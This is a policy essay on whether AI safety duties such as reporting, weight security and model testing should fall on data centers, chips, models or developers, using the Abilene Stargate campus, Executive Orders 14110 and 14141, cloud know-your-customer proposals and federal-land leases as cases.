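# Should AI safety obligations attach to data centers, chips, models or developers when the data centers are built first?

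## What is financed before anyone knows what it will train

An AI data center is one or more buildings that house chips specialized for AI, along with the power, cooling and network equipment they need. Companies use these facilities to train AI models and run them for customers. Several governments now want the companies behind the most capable models to test them for dangerous abilities, guard them against theft and report accidents. Lawmakers could attach these duties to the facility, the chips, the model, or the developer, meaning the company that trains the model.

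Data centers, chips, models and developers come into being at different times. Investors usually pay for the data center first, often years before a developer decides which model to train there. A safety condition in a building permit therefore takes effect before anyone can describe the model, while a duty on the finished model takes effect after investors have spent the money and the machines are running.

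### Chips, training and weights

A model like the one behind ChatGPT consists mostly of many billions of numbers called weights. During training, chips run the model on enormous amounts of text and other data, compare its output with the desired output, and adjust the weights to make the next attempt slightly better. Anyone who has the finished weights can run the model without training it again. Running it for users, called inference or serving, uses the same kinds of chips.

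Computing work is measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), and a model's training compute is the total FLOP used to train it. A cluster is a set of chips connected by a network fast enough for them to work on one training run. A cluster does not necessarily correspond to one building. Epoch AI's *Data Centers*, a directory by a research group that tracks AI construction, counts neighboring buildings as one data center whether or not a network joins them, and allows for experiments, training and deployment on the same site.

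Regulators like compute because it is physical. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) points out that tens of thousands of advanced chips are hard to hide, that an authority can withhold them more easily than data or an algorithm, and that anyone can count them and measure their speed. Very few firms make them. Regulators can therefore measure how much compute someone has more easily than they can establish what it is for. A 2023 essay in the magazine Asterisk noted that a proposed chip registry would look the same whether an owner used many chips for one large project or for lots of small ones. Heim and colleagues see a partial solution that works only once the machines are on. Serving a model needs constant internet traffic, while a training cluster typically reads data stored on site, so an operator can often tell them apart.

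### From a field to a training run

Someone first secures land and electricity. A builder then looks for a tenant, since a long lease to a rich company makes it much easier to borrow. Construction follows, then the chips, and the tenant decides what to run on them last. The order varies, and the stages overlap.

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) gives dates for seven American sites in Stargate, the $500 billion construction program of OpenAI, the cloud company Oracle and the investor SoftBank. Five of them broke ground between the summer of 2025 and early 2026, and Epoch AI expects all five to be complete by the end of 2028, roughly three years after construction began. Single buildings take less time, and the first one at Abilene, Texas, took about sixteen months from land clearing to operation. Connecting to the electricity grid can take so long that builders pay to avoid the wait, and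 at least three of the seven sites will burn natural gas on the premises. Cleanview, which tracks such projects by satellite, reports that the gas turbines at Abilene took thirteen months to install.

The chips come late and cost the most. Crusoe, the company that builds the Abilene campus, and its financial partners set up a $15 billion joint venture to fund the site, as Crusoe (2025) announced. Oracle's order of about 400,000 Nvidia chips for the same buildings came to some $40 billion, in a Financial Times report that DBTA's *Oracle Makes 40B Deal with NVIDIA for AI Data Center in Texas* relays. (Epoch AI's estimate for the entire campus is $31.2 billion, less than the reported price of the chips alone, so these sums are rough.)

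Developers also commit themselves far ahead. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed about $895.4 billion in spending commitments as it prepared to sell shares to the public, most of it for compute and infrastructure (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Eight days later, an amended filing raised the total to $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due within a year and obligations running to 2045 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*). Price is one reason for signing so early. Anthropic told investors that it pays significantly more for compute under short contracts than under multi-year deals.

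*Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives an earlier and lower total, but has more detail on timing. Deals worth $417 billion start in 2026 or 2027 and last between one and twenty years. Another $125 billion to $150 billion is for capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031. Developers release new models every few months, so nobody at Anthropic can say which Claude model will run on a machine that arrives in 2031. Even on machines it already rents, the company uses its own software to assign jobs to chips across several cloud providers, so what a given data center does on a given day depends partly on how Anthropic schedules its jobs.

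### A campus that changed its purpose

The planned use of a site can change greatly after it is approved, as it did in Abilene. In December 2021, eleven months before ChatGPT was released, Taylor County and the city approved a campus by Lancium, a Houston energy company, that would start at 200 megawatts and could grow past a gigawatt. Development Corporation of Abilene's *Taylor County and City of Abilene Announce Historic Partnership with Lancium* (2021) gives the expected use as "Bitcoin mining and other energy-intensive applications". Lancium spent money on the land and a substation. By June 2024 the plan was AI, and the local authorities amended their agreements to allow a larger development (Development Corporation of Abilene, 2024).

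In October 2024, a $3.4 billion joint venture financed the first two buildings, a 206-megawatt facility with room for up to 100,000 chips on a single network (Crusoe, 2024). A "Fortune 100 hyperscale tenant" had leased the whole facility, but Crusoe did not name the tenant and gave the purpose only as AI training and inference. Under the original arrangement, Oracle would rent the site and sublet it to Microsoft for OpenAI to use. After OpenAI and its partners unveiled Stargate in January 2025, that venture apparently took over the contract and Microsoft dropped out, though Construction Owners' *Crusoe begins second phase of Abilene data center adding six buildings* reports this only as an unconfirmed industry belief. When Crusoe began six more buildings, it declined to say whether they were for Stargate.

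The tenant for the next expansion changed before the financing closed, whereas the switch from Bitcoin to AI came after Lancium had already invested in the site. Workers began clearing land in November 2025 for two more buildings, which were planned for Oracle and OpenAI. By early March 2026 the two companies had dropped that plan. Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026) attributes the decision to drawn-out talks over financing and OpenAI's changing needs, and adds that Meta was considering the site. According to Gardizy, in *The Real Reason OpenAI Walked Away From an Oracle Stargate Expansion*, Oracle had planned to go ahead for a different AI customer but decided against it. On March 27 Crusoe announced Microsoft as the customer. *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn't want* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that OpenAI's head of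 compute said the company had put the capacity in other locations instead.

The campus has no single owner on whom a duty would naturally fall. According to Baxtel's industry directory entry *Lancium*, Lancium owns the land and electrical equipment, and Crusoe leases the ground. The Financial Times calls Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl the site's owners, which probably refers to the buildings. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, Oracle has a fifteen-year lease on the site and owns the chips in the first eight buildings, which OpenAI uses.

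| | Buildings 1 to 8 | Buildings 9 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Land and substations | Lancium | Lancium |
| Buildings | Crusoe with Blue Owl and other investors | Crusoe builds them; reports differ on whether Microsoft leases or has bought them |
| Chips | Oracle | Microsoft, from 2027 |
| User | OpenAI | Probably Microsoft |
| Models | OpenAI's | Not yet known |

Collins (2026), in *Crusoe said it had “paused” a plan*, reported in June that Crusoe had paused a project in Wyoming after failing to win customers, including Google. Google later bought the site with the approvals and power strategy already in place, according to Crusoe. Udinmwen (2026), in *West Texas is getting another huge data center campus*, reported that Crusoe filed plans in October 2026 for $4.8 billion of data centers in West Texas with no publicly known occupant.

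Builders often know who will use a data center before it opens. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* records that a $53 billion campus twenty kilometers from Abilene had a named chip owner (Oracle) and a named user (OpenAI) before any of its computing power came online. The investors surely also knew who the unnamed tenant of October 2024 was. A government that required the tenant's name as a condition of a permit would often get it, but it could not get a description of the models the tenant will train over a fifteen-year lease, because the tenant does not have one.

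### How many models fit in a building

The size of a facility does limit what it can train. The sum is simple:

training compute = number of chips × top speed of each chip × share of that speed in use × seconds

An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10^15 FLOP/s in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Chips run below their top speed because they spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other. If 100,000 chips of this speed average 40% of it, together they perform 4 × 10^19 operations a second, or roughly 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds).

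A developer could use all of that compute to train one very large model, to train thirty models with 10^25 FLOP each, or to answer users' questions for the whole ninety days. The building, its power connection and the number of chips would be the same in each case.

Abilene is bigger than this example. Epoch AI measures its capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips with the same total speed, and estimates about 127,000 for each of the eight buildings and 1.02 million for the whole campus. With the same assumptions, the campus could perform about 3 × 10^27 FLOP in ninety days. It would reach 10^26 FLOP in under three days and 10^25 in about seven hours. Several AI laws use those two numbers as compute thresholds, the amounts above which a legal duty applies. Epoch AI's figure for the campus, 2.02 × 10^21 operations a second, counts 8-bit arithmetic, which these chips perform about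 twice as fast as 16-bit. A developer that trained entirely in 8-bit could double the totals, so even a complete list of a building's chips does not determine exactly how much training it can do.

The sum does set an upper limit on what a facility can train. A facility with 1,000 such chips would need about 25 years for the 3 × 10^26 FLOP run, so an authority could fairly safely leave it alone if its only concern were whether the facility could train the largest models by itself. The limit is less useful for a developer with several sites. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that the largest training run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents if trends held. That is more than two facilities the size of Abilene, and each site's entry in a register would cover only part of the run.

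### Where to attach a duty, and when

The regulatory target is the facility, chip, model or developer on which a duty falls. The trigger is the measurable fact that activates the duty, such as a facility's megawatts, a model's training compute or a company's revenue. A law that applies above a certain amount of training compute may be mistaken for a rule about chips, even if its duties fall entirely on the developer and compute only determines which developers it covers. Another law could use megawatts as the trigger and require the cloud company that owns the chips to report its customers. Because legal duties always fall on a person or company, calling the facility the target means that the duty belongs to whoever holds the permit or lease, and that it stays with the site if the holder changes.

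The timing problem is much older than AI. The British technology policy scholar David Collingridge described it in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is young, a society can change its course cheaply but cannot foresee the harm. Once the harm is plain, so much depends on the technology that changing it has become slow and expensive.

Abilene's approval closely fits Collingridge's picture. In 2021 the county and the city had tax breaks to offer and the power to refuse, but no reason to ask about AI. In November 2026 they have eight working buildings and a tenant with a long lease. Models fit the picture less well. A building goes through its main approvals once, but it may train dozens of models afterward, and regulators get a new chance to apply rules with each one. They therefore lose less by waiting for the model than Collingridge's picture suggests, unless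 the first dangerous model does irreversible damage. Heim and colleagues reserve rules that apply before harm occurs for that situation, where the harm would be too large for anyone to compensate.

Collingridge's own advice was to prefer decisions that people can correct later. For a data center that means looking at what a rule does after its first day as well as on it. Four questions bring this out, and they apply to any of the targets:

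- What triggers the duty? At Abilene it could have been the 2021 approval, the 2024 financing, the first delivery of chips in June 2025, or the start of a particular training run.
- What can the authority know at that moment? In 2021 it could have known the acreage and the megawatts. By late 2024 it could also have learned the tenant's name and the planned number of chips. Nothing about a model's abilities was available at either date.
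- Who bears the duty, and can that party carry it out? Lancium can fence the land and meter the electricity. It cannot test OpenAI's models, and Oracle probably cannot either without OpenAI's help.
- What happens when the workload changes? If OpenAI had accepted a safety condition for the Abilene expansion in 2025, the condition might have lapsed when it left, bound Microsoft in its place, or followed OpenAI to the sites where it put the capacity instead. The drafters would have had to choose among these before they knew that anyone was leaving.

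## Executive Order 14110: reports on training runs and on computing clusters

On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring two kinds of report. Developers had to tell the government about their largest training runs, and anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large enough computing cluster had to report it. At a site like Abilene, the two reports would probably have come from different companies, since Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them.

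The order dealt with "dual-use foundation models", broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of weights that could seriously endanger security or public health, for instance by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. Nobody can observe such an ability before training, so the order used amounts of compute as stand-ins until Commerce chose its own criteria. The text in the Federal Register (2023) gives these triggers:

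- **Training run:** more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data are mainly biological sequences, such as DNA.
- **Cluster:** machines in a single data center, with network links of over 100 gigabits per second between them and a theoretical top speed of 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

### What each report shows

A cluster that performs 10^20 operations a second takes 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days, to reach the 10^26 operations that trigger a report on a training run. At 40% of top speed, a more realistic rate, the same run takes 29 days. In 16-bit arithmetic, about 100,000 H100 chips together perform 10^20 operations a second, which is somewhat less than Epoch AI's estimate for a single building at Abilene.

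Clusters too small to be reported can also complete a reportable run if given more time. About 33,000 H100s running at 40% of top speed would pass 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, and their owner would not have had to report the cluster. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a paper on the role cloud companies could play in AI regulation, acknowledges that the cluster duty would miss some machines able to train frontier models. The gap is far wider for biology models, where a hundred H100s could pass the 10^23 FLOP threshold in a month, so the government would have depended almost entirely on developers' own reports.

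The report on training runs required much more information than the one on computing clusters. A developer had to describe its current or planned training, who owned and held the model's weights, and how it protected the training and the weights from attack. It also had to submit the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. The order listed several subjects for these tests, including biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and the model's ability to copy itself.

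The owner of a cluster had to report only its existence, location and speed, so officials would not have learned who was renting it or what they were running. But officials would have known about the machines even if no developer had come forward, and they could have compared the owners' reports with the developers'. If Oracle reported a cluster that could finish a 10^26 run in a month and no developer reported a run, the Commerce Department could at least have asked why. There might well have been an innocent explanation, such as the chips serving users all month.

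### The rule that Commerce never finished

Commerce met its deadline on January 26, 2024, when its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls, issued a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing these models or planning to. BIS proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024) on September 11 and gave the public a month to comment.

Under the proposal, a company would email BIS each quarter if it was conducting a training run above 10^26 operations, acquiring a cluster above 10^20 operations a second, or planning either within six months. BIS would then send questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. Once it had nothing more to report, it would have to confirm this for seven consecutive quarters. The duty would cover American companies, their foreign branches, and anyone located in the United States. BIS left biological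 models to a separate survey.

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies would qualify, and that reporting would take all of them together 5,000 hours a year. That is about two and a half full-time jobs, a small burden for some of the richest companies in the world.

The proposal also raised the networking speed in the definition of a cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the condition that the machines sit in a single data center. Under the original wording, a company could have split its chips between two sites, joined them with a fast link and argued that neither site triggered the reporting requirement. The new wording would have counted the two sites as one cluster.

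Six months' notice is useful for a training run because the developer can still change its plans, but it is very late for a building. Under a six-month rule, Oracle would probably have reported the first building at Abilene in January or April 2025, shortly before its chips arrived but months after investors had financed it.

The legal basis for the reports was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president prepare American industry to supply the national defense. The Act also lets the government demand information for studies of what industry can supply. BIS therefore had to justify a report on AI safety as a study of military supply. It argued that makers of aircraft, satellites and security software were already using AI, so the government needed to know how many companies could build the most capable models, whether those models were reliable, and whether an enemy could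 steal or sabotage them. The argument is reasonable, but it supports only a duty to provide information. If a company had reported alarming test results, the proposed rule would not have let BIS stop the training or demand a safeguard.

Commerce also had to defend the compute thresholds. Omaar (2024) objected to their use in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. BIS acknowledged that the lowest threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". Biden's officials had set it for the next generation of models, and the order required Commerce to keep updating it. An unchanged threshold would have become outdated quickly as campuses the size of Abilene came into use.

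President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, through The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). BIS had not issued a final rule by then. A Commerce agenda from that spring, reproduced in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025), still listed the proposal at the "Final Rule Stage".

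### Asking the cloud company to check

The order provided no method of checking either report, so a developer could have hidden a training run by leaving it out. One possible remedy is to have the compute provider, the company that rents out the chips, do the checking.

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed customer checks modeled on the rules for banks, shortly before Biden signed the order. Banks must identify their customers, find out who really owns a client company and report suspicious activity. A compute provider would do the same for customers who buy very large amounts of compute, starting at roughly the amount used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. It would also ask what the compute was for and report customers who matched a high-risk profile set by the government.

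The provider already has most of the data it needs to track a customer's computing, because it bills by the chip-hour and can calculate from the bill the most FLOP the customer could have used. Egan and Heim suggest warning customers at 50% and 80% of the threshold and cutting off any who reach it without having passed the identity checks. Few customers would reach the threshold unexpectedly, because anyone who wants thousands of chips at once normally has to negotiate with the provider's sales team.

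The checks would therefore usually take place when the customer signs a contract, before training but often after the data center is built. How much the provider would learn depends on the contract. A startup that rents 20,000 chips for three months has probably planned a particular run. OpenAI's use of the Abilene campus is based on a fifteen-year lease, and at full size the campus would exceed any of these thresholds within days. After that, the provider would know only that OpenAI was still a customer.

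Heim and colleagues looked more closely at what a provider can observe after the customer moves in.

| Information | What it shows | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips rented and hours billed | The most compute the customer could have used | Hardly at all |
| Power use and traffic between machines | How hard the cluster is working, and probably whether it is training or serving | Yes, but the work becomes slower and more expensive |
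| Activity of each chip and its memory, which some providers collect | A closer estimate of the compute used | Yes, at a similar cost |
| Code, training data and model settings | What the model is, what it learned from and which tests the developer ran | The provider normally has no access |

Besides lacking internet traffic, large training runs are recognizable because tens of thousands of chips work at a steady rate and exchange data in regular ways. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers, trained on a public MIT collection of more than 3,000 jobs, that distinguished AI workloads of ten different designs with 95% accuracy. They doubt that the figure would hold in a commercial data center, because researchers had generated most of the data by running the jobs themselves, on only a few kinds of hardware. Even a 5% error rate could be too high if every error resulted in a false accusation to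 a regulator. They suggest asking customers to declare what they are running and using the software to flag declarations that look wrong.

A provider could therefore check fairly well whether a customer had used enough compute to trigger reporting, but it could check very little of the safety report. It could tell Commerce that a customer had probably used 2 × 10^26 FLOP on training, but not whether the model helped with biological weapons or whether the developer had tested for that. Some recent chips have a sealed processing area that might one day let a developer prove, without exposing its code, that it ran a given test. Heim and colleagues describe these techniques as still unproven in commercial use.

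Customers could also split a run, training a model partway with one provider, then copying the weights and continuing with the next. Bank customers split their transactions in a similar way after the law required banks to report those above $10,000 in a day, and Congress eventually made the practice a crime. Heim and colleagues reply that each new generation of models needs about ten times as much compute as the last, so a company that wanted to stay below a threshold set just above current models would need more than ten large providers, and there are hardly that many. That would hinder a company at the frontier, but a developer content with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP would need only two providers. To catch it, those providers would have to share information about their customers, which American antitrust law may restrict.

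### Privacy, self-owned clusters and legal authority

Customers trust cloud companies with their trade secrets, and many providers promise not to look at what runs on their machines. Foreign customers have further reason to worry because, according to Heim and colleagues, the American government used surveillance powers in 2022 to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts. If customers expect their provider to report on them to the government, some will move to a country that requires less reporting.

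This objection is fairly weak for the largest AI workloads. The scheme would cover a small number of companies that spend tens of millions of dollars or more, and it would mostly use figures that providers already keep for billing and maintenance. Providers could hold the records themselves and report only when they had reason to suspect a violation. The objection is stronger against the broader rule that Commerce proposed in early 2024, which would have required cloud companies to verify the identity of every foreign customer, however small.

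Self-owned clusters are harder to deal with because the provider and the developer are the same company, as when Google trains its models in its own data centers. Egan and Heim left in-house compute for further study. Heim and colleagues would include it, so that a company could not avoid oversight by calling its use internal, but they concede that the company would have every incentive to cover for itself. They suggest whistleblower protection and direct inspections. Once the government has inspectors on site, though, it has little need for an intermediary. Biden's cluster report is a better fit for these companies because it applied to whoever held the machines, whether or not they had a customer.

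Someone also has to check that providers comply. Egan and Heim recall that American regulators did not enforce the bank reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and that few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 then led to a sharp increase in reports.

The government's legal authority was patchy. Biden's order did bring in compute providers, but only for foreign customers. An American cloud company would have had to report any foreign person who trained a model with more than 10^26 operations on a cluster above the speed trigger. For this the order relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives the president power over dealings with foreigners during a declared national emergency. It does not reach an American developer that rents from an American provider. (California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, would have put customer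 checks on the operators of large clusters within the state's reach.)

Heim and colleagues conclude that Congress would have to pass a new law before providers could police domestic customers or halt their training runs. They also doubt that the Defense Production Act can support continuous checking. They may be too pessimistic about the Act. BIS chose to ask only for emails and written answers, but the passage it quoted in its proposal also allows inspection of a company's records and premises.

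### What is left in 2026

The order's duties to report training runs and clusters are gone, but some of their legal foundations survive. Trump's revocation did not affect the Defense Production Act or the 2012 order that delegates its powers to Commerce, so a later administration could probably send out another survey without asking Congress. The national emergency over cyberattacks also remains in effect, as the White House told Congress in March 2025. The list of revoked orders does not include an order from Trump's first term that directed Commerce to make cloud companies identify foreign account holders.

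Commerce had tried to carry out that older order and Biden's together. The comment period on its customer-identification rule closed in April 2024, and Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, expected a final rule by the end of that year. Issues in Science and Technology's *Closing the Remote Access Loop* still treats such checks as something the government has yet to introduce. It gives the example of Shenzhen University, which used restricted Nvidia chips through Amazon's cloud. This became known only because Reuters journalists searched Chinese procurement documents.

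Policymakers in Washington have since shifted their attention from what developers train to which foreigners can rent the chips. Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) describes a May 2025 BIS policy statement placing chips used for training AI under existing export controls that depend on what a company knows. Licenses can also carry security conditions for data centers abroad. But BIS has no authority to require a license when the chips stay in America and only the customer is foreign, according to the sponsors of a Senate bill quoted by the Office of Senator McCormick (2025).

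The House passed its own version, the Remote Access Security Act, on January 12, 2026. It would let the government extend export controls to remote use that could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a policy institute brief, supports the idea but finds the Senate's definition of cloud services too narrow. The bill was still moving through Congress on July 30, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). It covers access to controlled technology, so even if it passes, an American company that trains a model on its own cluster will have nothing to report under it.

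## Federal land for data centers: safety conditions in a lease

The Defense Production Act let Biden's officials demand information from AI companies, but not safeguards. The government can ask for more as a landlord, because a tenant can agree to terms that no regulator has the power to impose. On January 14, 2025, six days before leaving office, Biden signed Executive Order 14141, which offered companies federal land for AI data centers. A few of its conditions concerned the models.

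The Defense and Energy Departments each had to look for at least three sites, invite bids by March 31, pick winners by June 30 and write leases that aimed for full operation by the end of 2027. The companies would pay all costs, and federal agencies would speed up their permits. The schedule was ambitious, since projects this large often take years to permit, as the law firm Gibson Dunn's guide for bidders, *New Executive Order Outlines Program to Lease Federal Sites* (2025), points out.

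### A definition without a number

The land was for "frontier AI data centers". The order, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), defines one as an AI data center capable of developing, "within a reasonable time frame", a model that would "approximately match or surpass the state of the art" when developed. A model could meet this standard through either its performance or the compute used to develop it.

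The definition depends on what a facility could train, so a campus that only answers users' questions would still qualify if its machines could produce a leading model. The order sets no threshold in chips, megawatts or FLOP, so officials would have avoided the repeated updates that Biden's 2023 order required. A facility with 1,000 chips clearly falls outside the definition. A site that could do a third of a training run spread over several campuses is a harder case, because the definition covers only what a single data center can do.

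A moving standard could also let a tenant argue, partway through a long lease, that duties written for frontier data centers have lapsed. A data center that opens at the frontier in 2027 could fall behind it by 2032 if its chips aren't replaced. The government could avoid that argument by attaching the duties to the named site, however old its machines.

### Conditions on the building and on the models

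More than two years before the site was due to reach full capacity, each bidder had to describe the frontier training it proposed to do there. A bidder could have named a developer and estimated the size of a training run, but it could hardly have predicted the resulting model's abilities. None of the ten lease terms required the winner to follow its plan.

Most of the government's demands were about the building and the company behind it.

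| Subject | What the company had to do | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule | Aim to start building by January 1, 2026, and reach full capacity by the end of 2027 | Lease |
| Power | Obtain enough new clean power to match the site's use hour by hour | Lease |
| Costs | Pay market rent and cover environmental reviews, grid work and eventual removal | Lease |
| Labor | Present plans for high labor standards, such as prevailing wages and apprenticeships | Bid |
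| Security | Propose measures in the bid, then follow federal standards for cyber, physical and supply-chain security | Both |
| Investors | Report sources of money and exclude people the government considers a security risk | Lease |
| Chips | Buy a share of American-made advanced chips or plan to qualify them, if an AI developer owns and operates the site | Lease |
| Spare computing | Plan to offer it to startups and small firms | Lease |

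The security standards covered model weights as well as equipment. An owner could largely meet them without knowing what a model can do, because the same locks and access controls protect any weights in the building.

Two other terms dealt with the models directly. Owners and operators of frontier data centers had to sign a memorandum of understanding with the Commerce Department, through its AI Safety Institute, to help the institute evaluate models for serious risks. They also had to cooperate in recurring assessments of the national security implications of models developed on federal sites, and to offer the government access to those models on terms at least as good as market terms.

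None of the listed terms required a model to pass a test, or would have let the government halt training or block a release if the institute had found that a model could help someone build a biological weapon. The main testing duty was also rather weak, because a memorandum of understanding usually records the parties' intentions and creates few duties a court can enforce. A company could have signed one and then argued for months about which models to hand over, without clearly breaking its lease.

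### Later tenants and unplanned models

The testing term applied to models "developed, acquired, modified, run, or stored at the site", so it could cover a model in 2029 that the government knew nothing about in 2025. It also covered models that a developer trained elsewhere and only ran on federal land.

Binding the right company is harder. Biden's order allowed one company to own a facility and another to operate it, and its "non-Federal parties" were only the companies that contracted with the Defense or Energy Department. Suppose the Abilene data center stood on federal land and Crusoe held the lease. Crusoe would have to promise access to models that belong to OpenAI, which rents from Oracle, which rents from Crusoe. To reach OpenAI, the lease would have to require Crusoe to put the testing duty in its contract with Oracle, and require Oracle to put it in its contract with OpenAI. Government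 contracts often pass duties down to subcontractors in this way. If Microsoft replaced OpenAI, it would have to accept the same clause before it got the space.

The company holding the lease may also be sold. When the Energy Department later offered land at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, it proposed a lease of 20 to 30 years with options to renew, and allowed mergers and acquisitions only with the government's consent, according to Sweetspot, a service that summarizes government contract offers. The government could require the buyer to take over every duty in the lease as a condition of that consent.

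A lease gives the government less leverage over a model that leaves the site. OpenAI could train a model on federal land for three months, then copy the weights to a private data center and serve the model from there. The testing term would arguably still apply, since OpenAI developed the model on federal land, but the government would be enforcing it against a company that might no longer need the land.

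### If the tenant refuses

Biden's order mentioned penalties only for breaking rules on hardware security. It gave the Defense Department a year to write rules protecting the computing hardware on its sites, with "appropriate penalties", and required the Energy Department to impose much the same rules on its own sites. The order named no remedy for a refusal to show testers a model, so the government would have relied on whatever the lease provided and on ordinary contract law. A landlord can usually sue for damages, ask a court to make the tenant meet its obligations, or end the lease.

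None of these remedies suits a missed safety test very well. The government would struggle to put a dollar value on a test that never happened. A court order might arrive after the developer had released the model. A tenant might not believe a threat of eviction, since the companies would own the facilities they built and officials would have to shut down a working campus worth billions of dollars. Eviction also would not recover any model weights. A better lease would set smaller penalties in advance, such as a daily payment until the testers get access.

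Enforcement would also depend on who was in office. The order gave outsiders no right to sue the government for failing to act, and a later administration could ignore a breach of the lease or agree to weaker terms. Still, a signed lease is harder to undo than an executive order, because the president cannot simply revoke a contract.

### Trump's order drops the model duties

Trump revoked Biden's order on July 23, 2025, with a single sentence in Executive Order 14318. The Energy Department had not yet asked for bids, so it never leased a site on Biden's terms.

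The new order, in the Federal Register's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), defines a data center project as a facility that needs more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI training, inference, simulation or synthetic data. A project qualifies for federal help in any of four ways:

- its sponsor commits at least $500 million;
- it adds more than 100 megawatts of load;
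- it protects national security;
- the secretary of defense, the interior, commerce or energy designates it.

Every data center project exceeds 100 megawatts by definition, so the other three routes matter mainly for the power plants, transmission lines and chip factories that the order also covers.

Under the order, a qualifying project may get loans, grants, tax incentives, faster environmental reviews and federal land. The order imposes no duties concerning models, such as testing them, protecting their weights or giving the government access, but it does not forbid agencies from putting such terms in a lease.

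A 100-megawatt facility could train a very large model. It would finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in a little over three weeks if it had as much computing power per megawatt as the first two buildings at Abilene and ran at 40% of top speed. The 100-megawatt trigger would therefore have covered many of the facilities that worried Biden's officials, but Trump's officials use it to decide who gets help.

### The companies on federal land

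In April 2025 the Energy Department listed sixteen possible sites and later chose four for bidding: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina (World Nuclear News, *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project*, 2026). The department judged bids on technological readiness, finances and plans for permits (World Nuclear News, *Data centres and energy proposals sought for Savannah River*). Winners would have to pay for, build, run and eventually remove everything. Mondaq's *Department of Energy Solicits Proposals for AI Data Centers and Co-Located Power* says bidders should expect the land "as is, where is", possibly contaminated. At Idaho, applicants could discuss providing computing resources (McDonald, Greenberg and colleagues, *DOE Opportunity to Lease INL Land for AI Data Centers*, 2025), whereas Biden's order would have required every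 leaseholder to plan for sharing spare capacity.

The largest of these projects is at Paducah, a former uranium enrichment plant. On July 29, 2026, the Department of Energy chose the investment firm Brookfield to develop and operate a 1.8-gigawatt campus there, and the power company NextEra to build and own its energy supply. *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) puts the private investment at more than $100 billion, and the department expects construction to finish in 2031. The announcement covers electricity prices, jobs and cleanup in some detail, but it does not mention models or name an AI developer. The lease may contain terms that the department did not announce.

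At Savannah River, the engineering contractor Amentum won the right to negotiate a "phased lease" for a one-gigawatt data center. ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026) reports that the Department of Energy also announced a project in March 2026 at Portsmouth, another old enrichment plant, in Ohio. But Pounds reported in August, in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*, that the department was not accepting the proposals it had requested for Oak Ridge and had turned to Ohio and Kentucky.

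Neither Brookfield nor Amentum is known for training AI models. To test what developers train on these sites, the government would need the same chain of clauses that Abilene would have needed. At Paducah, it would have to write those clauses for a tenant that Brookfield may not find for years.

### Faster permits for everyone

Congress has since sped up federal reviews on both private and federal land. Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act on December 3, 2026 (Geman, *President Trump signs landmark infrastructure permitting bill*, 2026). Agencies will have one year to finish a shorter environmental assessment and two years to finish a full impact statement, according to EconoTimes' *House Sends Senate-Amended Permitting Package to Trump After 249-176 Vote* (2026). Recent impact statements took 4.2 years on average.

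The act also makes "computational-load" customers pay the transmission costs assigned to them. That category includes AI training and deployment, software services and cryptocurrency mining, so it would have covered the Abilene campus both as a planned Bitcoin mine and as an AI campus. The provisions EconoTimes lists include no duty concerning models. ABC News' *Senate approves bill to speed up permitting reviews* (2026) reports that Oregon's two senators wanted to add a ban on data centers on public land, but the Senate passed the bill without amendments from rank-and-file members.

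### Would bidders go elsewhere?

The argument for putting safety terms in a lease is that the government has the most bargaining power before it signs. At that point the company has spent little on the site, and officials can reject the proposal without closing a working data center. At Paducah, a clause giving testers access would have been easy to add in 2026. By 2031 Brookfield and its partners will have $100 billion at stake, and probably contracts with tenants who never agreed to testing.

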